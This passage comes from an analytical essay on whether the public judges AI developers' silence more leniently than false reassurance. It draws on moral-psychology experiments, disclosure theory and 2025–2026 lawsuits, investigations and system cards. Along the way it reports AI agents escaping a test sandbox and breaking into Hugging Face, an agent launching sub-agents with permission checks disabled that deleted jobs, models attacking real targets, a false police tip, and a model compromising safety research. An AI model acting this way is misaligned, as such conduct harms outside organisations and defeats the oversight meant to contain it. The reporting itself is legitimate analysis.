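Critics have also objected to numbers they considered too high. Anthropic suggested that its Mythos model had made staff four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything. That is a charge of exaggeration against a company that METR thought had said too little on a closely related subject.

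The choice of bound can also make a figure seem higher or lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a system card from about six weeks before METR's study put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. If the true figure were 1.9, "at least 1.5" and "not yet 2" would both be correct, and "around twice as quickly", the summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), would be roughly correct.

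Research on valence framing gives a rough idea of how much such choices matter. Valence framing means describing the same options by their good or bad outcomes, such as lives saved or lives lost. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. When separate groups saw the two descriptions, the average effect was d = 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias.

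On the 100-point scale from the tennis replication, those effects would be gaps of roughly 12 and 5 points. The larger gap is about the size of the gap between acts and omissions. With the smaller gap, a randomly chosen person who heard the harsher description would give a harsher rating than a randomly chosen person who heard the other description about 56% of the time.

Applying these numbers to developers takes some guesswork, because the experiments tested moral judgments in general and didn't compare blaming a company for "understating a danger" with blaming it for "overstating safety." The description that mentions danger is presumably harsher, but nobody has checked. Still, the corrected effect of 0.22 is close to the 0.25 difference between the insurer that denied using AI and the one that boasted about it. If a survey described company C's denial to one group as hiding a danger and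 to another as overstating safety, the wording alone could produce a difference of that size.

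## How AI developers have been judged in 2025 and 2026

Outside experiments, the people who judge AI developers choose their own words and which cases to judge. In 2025 and 2026 they included state attorneys general, a federal regulator, researchers at rival companies and the US president. Critics complained about late and missing system cards and gave developers low grades for them, while state governments sued over alleged false reassurance. People who suspected developers of exaggerating danger mostly just said so in public.

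This supports the view that people judge silence more leniently than false reassurance, but less strongly than it first appears to, partly because the silent developers were also the ones whose conduct had not obviously hurt anyone.

### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish a system card, which it calls a model card, until 16 April. Google said this was because the first release was experimental. Researchers complained that the card gave little detail about dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise from a 2024 summit in Seoul, where developers had agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

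The lawmakers complained about a broken promise, which fits the evidence that silence looks worse when someone owed an explanation. But the Seoul commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty, so the lawmakers could do little more than complain.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card at all. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Both worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had in fact tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI had results and had chosen not to publish them. It released a card in August, which included scores above those of human experts on some biology tests.

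Grok 4 is about the closest public match for company A, which ran a hazardous-task test and left it out of its system card. However, company A's readers see a card that looks complete and conclude that nothing is wrong, whereas Grok 4's first users saw no card and could tell that xAI had told them nothing. They had less reason to feel deceived, so the fact that xAI faced only criticism is weak evidence of how people would react to a system card that omits a test.

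The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) judges developers more systematically. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked seven AI researchers and governance experts to grade nine companies on evidence collected by 3 June 2026. For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B−, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI got a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral got a D−.

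These grades measure companies' silence only roughly, because just two of the ten indicators behind them are directly about reporting serious incidents and extreme risks. Others include a company's lobbying on safety regulation and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The reviewers graded testing for dangerous capabilities separately, under risk assessment, where xAI got a D− and four other companies failed.

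The reviewers could also mark a company down only for gaps they could see, so a developer that left an alarming test result out of an otherwise thorough card would probably have done well. A high grade for sharing information doesn't guarantee that the information is accurate. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies whose leaders reassure the public in ways that don't match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

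### California's suit against OpenAI

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on models it was testing had escaped the sandbox meant to isolate them and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later.

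The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. He also alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI disputes this portrayal.

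Bonta's main charge is false reassurance. The alleged misstatements are about OpenAI's protections, like company B's claim that its safeguards block 99% of misuse attempts. Bonta doesn't argue that OpenAI hid its models' hacking skills, and he points out that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

The phrase "ignored or missed" leaves open whether OpenAI knew the truth, as company B did with the true figure on file. If OpenAI saw that agents were escaping and kept promising secure testing, the comparison holds. If it overlooked the signs, the case looks more like Anthropic's failure to notice that its bioweapon filters were off on contractors' platforms, which is a failure of care more than of honesty.

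Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to Bonta, it answered his subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This is probably harder to excuse than leaving a test out of a system card, because OpenAI was responding to a direct question, as in the negotiation experiments, and the question came from an official with legal authority.

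Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. It wants the court to stop the practices, order the return of money people lost because of them, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant found responsible. At that rate, 400 violations would total $1 million, so any penalty will depend heavily on how the court counts violations. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

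OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack that included detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. OpenAI also said it had notified the affected organisations and would keep working with the attorney general.

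This reply answers the charge of silence better than the charge of false reassurance. Reports published after the attack are evidence that OpenAI became more open, but they can't show that its earlier assurances were accurate. If every lab has the same problem, that is a reason to ask why California sued only one of them, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI's public statements were true.

### The eight state suits over ChatGPT

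A month earlier, on 14 October, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Most of the reported allegations are that ChatGPT harms users by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia, preying on teenagers, and coaching people to hurt themselves or others.

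The states also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, while the company undermined safety in pursuit of profit. That is a charge of false reassurance, but it is vaguer than California's, because how much testing is adequate is more open to dispute than whether a sandbox held the agents.

OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Levy (2026) adds in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the company said its version for teenagers had safeguards against content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders. OpenAI introduced that version in August, and all the incidents in the suits may predate it. The states said it was far from clear that the current version was less dangerous.

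Some of the attorneys general led their public statements with accusations of dishonesty. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said that OpenAI was "lying to Iowans". The Arizona Attorney General's Office titled its announcement *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, giving deception about ChatGPT's safety as the reason for the suit. Most state attorneys general are elected, so their choice of words is a small clue to what they expect voters to resent. It also fits what the paint-shop experiments found about when people use the word "lie".

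But it is hard to tell from these suits how much of the anger is about the misstatement. A parent whose child came to harm after talking to a chatbot would probably blame the company even if it had never made claims about testing.

### The federal investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Its spokesperson declined to comment further, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

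Two weeks later, the agency sent each company a civil subpoena more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the agency asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards, and privacy policies. An agency spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the subpoenas concerned potential consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

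On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands, though the agency didn't name them. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day. It warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

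It is unclear what kind of misstatement, if any, the FTC has in mind. The consultant Markus Brinsa points out in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026) that the agency hasn't said whether it is building a case about deception, unfairness or both. A case about pure silence would probably have to rest on unfairness. Marketing materials would help with a deception case. Records of incidents could help with either, since they show what a company knew at the time, whether or not it was making claims.

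Those records may also show that companies sometimes seemed to be keeping quiet about problems they hadn't yet noticed. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's earliest break-ins sat in its logs for about three months before the company found them, and that OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security breach and only later as part of a wider pattern in its models' behaviour. Failing to notice a problem isn't concealment, though people may still blame a company for not looking.

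### Accusations of exaggerated danger

Developers have also been accused of exaggerating danger. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking skills, and some critics dismissed the announcement as marketing. The Future of Life Institute says the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. It could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run.

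Redwood Research made a more specific objection, to the claim that Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. One can easily accept that objection and still believe the hacking results. The US government evidently took the danger seriously. In June, the Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a later model with more safeguards, days after its release.

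The accusations intensified in September, after the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned in essays and speeches that their own systems could endanger humanity. Uljan Sharka, who runs the European AI company Domyn and sells a competing product, said the two companies were lying. He argued that AI progress has plateaued, that the labs train their models to produce the frightening behaviour, and that the talk of doom props up their valuations before they sell shares to the public (VandeHei, 2026, *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*). Anthropic and OpenAI said their fears were real and came from private tests and models Sharka had never seen.

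Sharka's motive doesn't make him wrong, but the July attack is evidence against his claim. Hugging Face, a separate company, detected the break-in before OpenAI did. The attack also led to an investigation and a lawsuit, which makes it less likely that OpenAI staged its agents' behaviour for effect. The developers' answer, "You haven't seen our tests", may well be true, but it relies on the public trusting evidence that only the developers hold, and a developer could give the same answer to defend an exaggeration.

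Other critics had political reasons for doubt. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports both remarks and quotes the developers' replies. Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI noted that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which is better evidence of sincerity than a speech because a pause delays the company's own work.

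Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a subtler complaint in the same article. She objected that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing dangers, such as the use of AI in war. That is closer to accusing the companies of a half-truth than of inventing dangers, because their warnings could all be accurate and still leave people worried about the wrong things.

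None of these critics took a developer to court over exaggeration. That fits the insurance experiment's explanation that people expect companies to boast. Another, simpler reason is that it is hard to identify anyone who lost money or came to harm because a developer made its model sound too dangerous. This could change once the companies sell shares, because an investor who overpaid because of an inflated claim about a model's abilities would have a measurable loss.

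### Why false reassurance has drawn the lawsuits

The table includes one more case for comparison, Anthropic's February 2026 risk rating, which overlooked the platforms where its bioweapon filters were off.

| Case | Kind of misstatement | Direction | Harm beforehand | Who judged | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's late card | Silence for three weeks | Left danger unclear | None known | Researchers, British lawmakers | Criticism and an open letter |
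| Grok 4's missing card | Silence for about six weeks | Left danger unclear | None known | Researchers at rival companies | Criticism, then a card |
| Low grades for information sharing | Mostly silence | Left danger unclear | Not the basis of the grade | Seven experts | A published grade |
| Anthropic's filter gap | False reassurance, apparently by mistake | Overstated safety | None found | Anthropic and the press | A corrected rating |
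| California's suit | False reassurance and withholding, both alleged | Overstated safety | Break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere | State attorney general | A lawsuit |
| Eight state suits | False reassurance, alleged | Overstated safety | Deaths and injuries, alleged | State attorneys general | Eight lawsuits |
| FTC investigation | Not specified | Not specified | Break-ins at several organisations | Federal regulator | Subpoenas and demands for testimony |
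| Warnings about AI danger | Exaggeration, alleged | Overstated danger | None specified | A competitor, politicians | Public criticism |

The lawsuits all concern alleged false reassurance, but they also all followed alleged harm. Anthropic's filter gap helps separate the two, because the company overstated its safety but found no clearly concerning misuse. No known lawsuit followed. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports likewise led to public argument. False reassurance without harm seems to have had about the same consequences for a developer as silence did.

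OpenAI's treatment before and after the attack supports the same conclusion. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and its reviewers then ranked the company second of nine overall. OpenAI had presumably already given many of the assurances that Bonta now calls misleading. The reviewers and Bonta were doing different jobs, but the attack had also changed how those assurances would look to anyone examining them.

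Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with stories about medical decisions. Students rated a doctor's decision as better when the patient did well than when the patient did badly, even though the students knew everything the doctor had known. Those who were asked said that results shouldn't affect such ratings, but their ratings still showed the effect.

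The replication by Jamison and colleagues allows a rough comparison of the effect on silence and on lying. Arranged by outcome, its immorality ratings for Ellen, the witness who protects the guilty driver, look like this:

| What Ellen does | Police fine the guilty driver | Police fine the innocent driver |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 57 | 73 |
| Lies | 75 | 80 |

Ellen's silence was rated 16 points worse when an innocent person suffered because of it. That difference is larger than the 11-point gap the meta-analysis suggests between acts and omissions in general. Silence with a bad result was rated about the same as a lie with a harmless result.

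Comparing Grok 4's missing card with OpenAI's assurances is like comparing the top left cell of this table with the bottom right. The gap between those cells is 23 points. Lying adds about 6 or 7 points when both outcomes are bad and 18 when both are good, so it accounts for between a quarter and four-fifths of the gap, and the outcome accounts for the rest. These figures come from a single story, and the evidence that outcomes matter more for silence than for lies is weak. Still, they show how easily someone could mistake a reaction to harm for a reaction to dishonesty.

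Judging a developer partly by the outcome can be reasonable. Participants in these experiments know what the person in the story knew, but outsiders have to guess what a developer knew. A break-in is evidence that a sandbox was weaker than the company claimed. The judgment is biased when people treat the break-in as proof that the company must have known about the weakness, or when they blame the company more than an equally careless competitor that avoided a break-in by luck.

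The timing suggests that the attack did not prompt all of the official action. Brinsa reports that, according to officials, the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Smalley reports that Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI in June for releasing a product it allegedly knew could harm consumers. But people were already alleging that chatbots had harmed users, so neither case shows officials acting on a misstatement alone.

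The law has a similar effect to outcome bias. Consumer protection statutes cover misleading statements more easily than pure silence, so a prosecutor with evidence of both has good reason to lead with the statements, whichever seems more shameful. California's reporting duties under SB 53 weren't yet in force when Google and xAI held back their model cards in 2025, so the lack of lawsuits over those cards is poor evidence that officials would forgive the same silence today.

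Unequal detection may distort the record even more. Suppose developers are responsible for 100 serious silences and 100 equally serious false reassurances. Silences leave little trace, so outsiders discover 5 of them, compared with 50 of the false reassurances. If officials sue over one in five discovered cases of each kind, they will file one suit over silence and ten over false reassurance. Anyone counting lawsuits would conclude that officials judge false reassurance ten times as harshly, even though they treated both kinds the same.

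The numbers are invented, but California's case shows how the process can work. OpenAI told the attorney general's office about more than 80 losses of control only after the office had started investigating. If the agents had never reached Hugging Face, the attorney general might not have asked, and nobody outside the company would have known there was anything to disclose.

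## Whether the prospect of blame changes what developers disclose

Outsiders rarely discover that a developer has left out a test result, and the experiments suggest that they judge the omission fairly leniently when they do. Both the low risk of discovery and the leniency give developers a reason to leave out alarming results. Psychologists have found that people choose omissions partly to avoid punishment, at least when less than a dollar is at stake. But economists have a well-known argument that withholding information shouldn't help, because readers will assume the worst.

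### Letting the clock run out

For an experiment published in 2011, the psychologists Peter DeScioli, John Christner and Robert Kurzban recruited 225 people online to play a game. One player, the owner, started with a dollar. Another, the taker, had 15 seconds to press a button and take either 10 cents or 90 cents of it. If the taker let the time run out, the computer took the whole dollar, destroyed 15 cents and gave the taker the other 85. Doing nothing was therefore worse for both players than taking 90 cents.

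In some games, a third player could then fine the taker up to 30 cents, at no personal cost.

| What the taker did | Taker got | Owner got | Chosen when nobody could punish | Chosen when a third player could punish | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took 10 cents | 10¢ | 90¢ | 8% | 3% | 2.8¢ |
| Took 90 cents | 90¢ | 10¢ | 64% | 46% | 20.8¢ |
| Let the time run out | 85¢ | 0¢ | 28% | 51% | 14.4¢ |

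The threat of a fine raised the share of takers who let the time run out from 28% to 51%. After the average fine, a taker kept about 71 cents by letting the time run out, compared with about 69 cents by taking 90 cents.

The original option appealed to takers because it didn't look like a choice, not simply because they liked the 85-cent outcome. In a follow-up where they had to press a button to get that outcome, only 15% chose it when a third player could punish them, compared with 6% when nobody could, a difference that could be chance. Third players also fined it more heavily than taking 90 cents (about 30 cents against 19).

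The threat of punishment mostly changed how people took the money, and there is no sign that it reduced the taking. In a second experiment, with 186 new people, takers could split the dollar evenly. When a third player could punish them, the share who let the time run out rose from 21% to 49%, while the share who split the money evenly fell from 32% to 17%. The groups were small, so the fall in even splits might be chance. By analogy, a developer that fears blame might publish fewer false figures but leave out more true ones, leaving its readers no better informed.

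The third player always saw what the taker had done, whereas a developer's silence often goes unnoticed, which makes silence more attractive than the game suggests. But the leniency came from onlookers. Third players rated doing nothing as less wrong than taking 90 cents (4.3 against 5.5 on a 7-point scale), while owners rated the two about equally (4.4 against 4.6), so a developer that expects to answer to the people its model has harmed has less to gain from staying silent.

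Fear of punishment may not be the only reason people prefer omissions. In *Legitimate lies*, Pittarello and colleagues had people play heads or tails online for a prize and warned them that the software sometimes got the result wrong. Some losing players saw a message that they had won, while others saw the correct result. The researchers asked everyone to report any errors, so the first group could cheat by keeping quiet, while the second had to invent an error. Players cheated more when they only had to keep quiet. Later experiments suggest that the false message made them feel more entitled to cheat.

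A developer is in the equivalent position when the public already believes its model is harmless. People who would never write a false sentence may feel it is legitimate to leave that belief uncorrected. If so, some developers would stay silent even if they expected no leniency for it.

### Why silence might not pay

The opposing argument is that buyers' inferences can lead sellers to disclose, even if nobody would be angry at them for staying silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling boxes that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but can leave the box unlabelled. Buyers reason that a seller with three apples would have written "at least three", so an unlabelled box must be empty. The seller expects this, and so labels every box honestly.

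In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can hide data about a product but can't falsify it. The buyer's best response is to assume that anything withheld is very unfavourable, which Milgrom called "extreme skepticism".

Suppose five developers run the hazardous-task test, and their models complete 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 60% of the tasks. Readers know these five scores but not which developer got which. If nobody publishes, readers expect each model to score the average, 32%, so the three developers with lower scores gain by publishing. Readers then expect 50% from the other two, so the developer with 40% publishes as well. Only the developer with 60% is left, and readers can infer its exact score even if it doesn't publish. Economists call this unravelling.

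If disclosure worked like this, silence would hide nothing, so it wouldn't matter how leniently people judged it. But the argument assumes that sellers can't lie, that disclosure costs nothing, and that buyers know when a seller is holding something back. The last assumption often fails for system cards because readers don't know which tests the developer ran.

Every seller must also want to push buyers' beliefs in the same direction. Sellers of apples do, but a high score on a hacking test may both alarm regulators and attract customers who want a model that can secure their software. A missing score could therefore be high or low, depending on which audience the developer was worried about.

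### Readers who aren't suspicious enough

Unravelling can fail even when all these conditions hold. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested unravelling with 324 people who each played 45 rounds of a simple game. The computer showed a sender a secret number from 1 to 5, and the sender either reported it truthfully or said nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guess was more accurate, and senders earned more when the guess was higher. In theory, every sender with a 2 or above should report it, and receivers should treat silence as a 1.

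Senders reported their number about 95% of the time when it was a 4 or 5 and more than 80% of the time when it was a 3, but only 44.5% of the time when it was a 2 and 11% when it was a 1. Staying silent with a 2 was the right choice, because receivers who heard nothing guessed too high. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, unreported numbers averaged 2.6, and receivers' guesses about them averaged 3.4.

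Receivers knew that senders hid low numbers, but underestimated how often senders reported higher ones. When players got no feedback, receivers thought senders reported about 27% of 2s, but senders actually reported about 43%. Receivers therefore too often took silence to mean a 2 or a 3. Raising the stakes tenfold didn't noticeably reduce their losses.

When players learned the true number after every round, they approached the theoretical result, and receivers had almost stopped guessing too high by the last 15 rounds. Jin and colleagues also showed some players how often senders overall had reported and withheld each number, but this made no significant difference.

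This weakens the case for relying on readers' suspicion to discipline AI developers. Someone who reads a system card almost never learns afterwards what it left out. General criticism that developers often omit things is closer to the overall statistics that didn't help. Specialists who compare one card with the next may be warier than the people in this experiment, but the customers, journalists and voters whose reactions a developer worries about probably aren't.

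### What silence costs the invented developer

Company A, whose model completes 60% of the hazardous tasks, can publish the result, leave it out or deny it. Suppose the company loses 30 units by publishing, through lost sales, extra protections and criticism. If it leaves the result out, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, and the penalty is then 60. If it denies the result, the chance is the same but the penalty is 100. These numbers are invented, but the penalty for leaving the result out is 60% of the penalty for denying it, which is not far from the ratio in the money game, where the average fine for doing nothing was 69% of the fine for taking 90 cents.

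The expected cost of silence or denial is the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty.

| Assumptions | Disclosure | Silence | Denial | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of discovery, penalties of 60 for silence and 100 for denial | 30 | 12 | 20 | Silence |
| Chance of discovery rises to 50% | 30 | 30 | 50 | Disclosure and silence |
| Penalty for silence rises to 100 | 30 | 20 | 20 | Silence and denial |
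| Both changes | 30 | 50 | 50 | Disclosure |

Neither change alone is enough to make disclosure the best choice for the developer. If a duty to disclose makes people condemn silence as harshly as denial, but nobody checks compliance, company A still does better by hiding the result, as the third row shows. Audits and whistleblowers instead raise the chance that the result is discovered.

A fairly small risk from each insider adds up. Suppose 200 employees know about the result, and each independently has a 1 in 500 chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33%. The expected loss from silence would still be only about 20 with a penalty of 60, but it would be about 33 with a penalty of 100, slightly more than the loss from disclosure.

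Readers' suspicion of silence can lead a company to lie rather than disclose. If readers notice that the test is missing and assume the worst, company A loses 42 by staying silent: the same 30 it would lose by disclosing, plus the expected penalty of 12. Disclosure is then better than silence, but denial is better than both, with an expected loss of only 20. Grossman and Milgrom avoid this problem by assuming that nobody can lie. Where lying is possible, suspicion of silence leads to honesty only if the expected penalty for denial exceeds the 30 lost by disclosing. At a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to be above 150.

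Real companies are unlikely to know these numbers, and many of the people who write system cards would publish a bad result because they think that's the right thing to do. The table is more useful for working out which changes would matter than for predicting what any particular developer will do.

### System cards and redactions

None of the available cases isolates the effect of blame, because developers may also withhold information for competitive, security or legal reasons. Successive system cards are the most natural place to check whether developers are disclosing less over time. Simula's comparison of Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier ones found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination (test questions that had ended up in a model's training data). Those details were useful to readers because contamination can inflate scores.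 But they can also help competitors, and Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI and Google did.

Anthropic's card did include bad results, such as a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research tasks. Simula complained that Anthropic reported this and other declines quietly, under a reassuring headline. Burying a result in a long document is an easy compromise for a company that worries about blame, because it can show that it disclosed the result and few people will read that far. But an author who sincerely thought the declines were minor would have arranged the card in much the same way, and one comparison of five cards from one company is weak evidence of a trend.

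Redactions are easier to interpret because readers can see that something is missing. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes several redactions in the report of the same name. Anthropic removed descriptions of specific weaknesses in the monitoring of its internal AI agents, to keep them out of search indexes and future training data. It also removed caveats about six of its ten listed protections against model theft, without saying which six.

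These are good security reasons, but an embarrassed company would give the same ones, since a weakness in monitoring is both dangerous to publish and unflattering. In METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and the stated reason for withholding them was competition. Following Milgrom's advice and assuming that every redaction hides something bad would be too harsh where a company would also redact good news, and forecasts of rapid progress are good news to an investor.

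An outside reviewer who sees the full text makes a redaction harder to abuse. METR published two reviews of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report, one of the text it originally received and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. This is perhaps the clearest sign in these cases that criticism alters what a developer publishes. But Anthropic may have made changes because it found the criticism convincing rather than because it feared looking bad.

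### Disclosures that seem to go against a developer's interest

In August, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors, which is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid blame. The filters had logged nothing during that time, and Anthropic's own search found no concerning misuse, so an outsider would probably not have discovered the gap. Based on the numbers in the cost table, a developer trying to avoid blame would clearly have done better to say nothing.

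The same report describes an even more obscure failure. An employee whose AI use wasn't being logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm that.

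Anthropic's disclosure of another incident in the report was much less voluntary. In July the AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models with internet access, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The institute, a government body, already had the records, so Anthropic had little to gain from silence. This disclosure is therefore weaker evidence of candour than the disclosure of the deleted jobs.

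The filter disclosure also has less generous explanations. Many employees presumably knew about the gap, and Anthropic had published a February risk rating that didn't account for it. Leaving that rating uncorrected would have looked much worse if someone had exposed the gap later, especially after a share sale. Anthropic may also want a reputation for openness. It has proposed requiring developers to publish system cards and a risk report at least every six months, and it's easier to argue for a rule that you already follow and some competitors don't.

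Candour can also do a company less harm than it fears. thezvi wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, but wouldn't have expected Anthropic to disclose them all. Readers who already assume the worst have little reason to punish a company for confirming part of what they assumed. This is the reasoning behind unravelling, although thezvi is only one reader, and an unusually attentive one.

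### Following a competitor

Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching old test logs after OpenAI disclosed a similar event. Then in October, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*, Anthropic reported a series of incidents involving federal and local government websites, including one in which Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

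This only partly resembles unravelling, in which each disclosure makes other companies' silence more suspicious. In theory the developer with the best news speaks first, but OpenAI went first with some of the worst, and it could hardly have kept the attack secret because Hugging Face had already detected it. A simpler explanation is that the attack led companies, officials and journalists to look for similar cases, which made discovery more likely for everyone. Disclosure may also have become less damaging, since a company gets less attention for reporting a problem that its main competitor has just admitted to.

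Anthropic may also not have known about the break-ins until it searched, in which case fear of blame explains, at most, why it searched. It also had a practical reason to publish. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that the incidents took place in other organisations' test environments, and that it has asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Asking for that would be difficult without explaining what had gone wrong.

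Some voluntary disclosures carry hardly any risk of blame. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of attempts to use Claude for malicious purposes, all of which Anthropic disrupted. Publishing such cases helps other companies defend themselves, but it also makes the developer look good at catching misuse. The case studies leave out the attacks Anthropic missed, partly because it doesn't know about them.

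### A threshold met in a share prospectus

Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared three versions of the relevant passage in the company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
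| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in the past, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" |

The last version also dropped a sentence saying that Anthropic hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that Anthropic didn't think that model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two documents don't contradict each other, because the policy counts expected acceleration across models as well as what a single model can do.

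Anthropic's franker statement came after METR published its criticism of the August report on 5 November, so public criticism may have pushed Anthropic into making it. But the wording had already begun to change on 2 November. Anthropic had presumably seen METR's findings by then, since it chose the redactions, and those findings may have persuaded the company. Its own research may also have sped up.

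Legal duty explains the disclosure at least as well as fear of blame does. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a sale of 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. A company that omits a required material fact from a registration statement can be liable to the people who buy the shares. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page two days later. If fear of public blame had been the main motive, Anthropic would have had more reason to announce the determination where the public would look.

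It's also unclear whether investors saw the statement as bad news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October version as a business plan built on using AI to improve AI, which Anthropic argued it needed to keep up with competitors. Shareholders may see faster automated research as the main reason to buy, even though people worried about losing control of AI see it as a danger. Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and trying to sound like a normal business.

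### When warnings become evidence

In the same week as the 10 November filing, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop them developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. It also cites Anthropic's warning in its new filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

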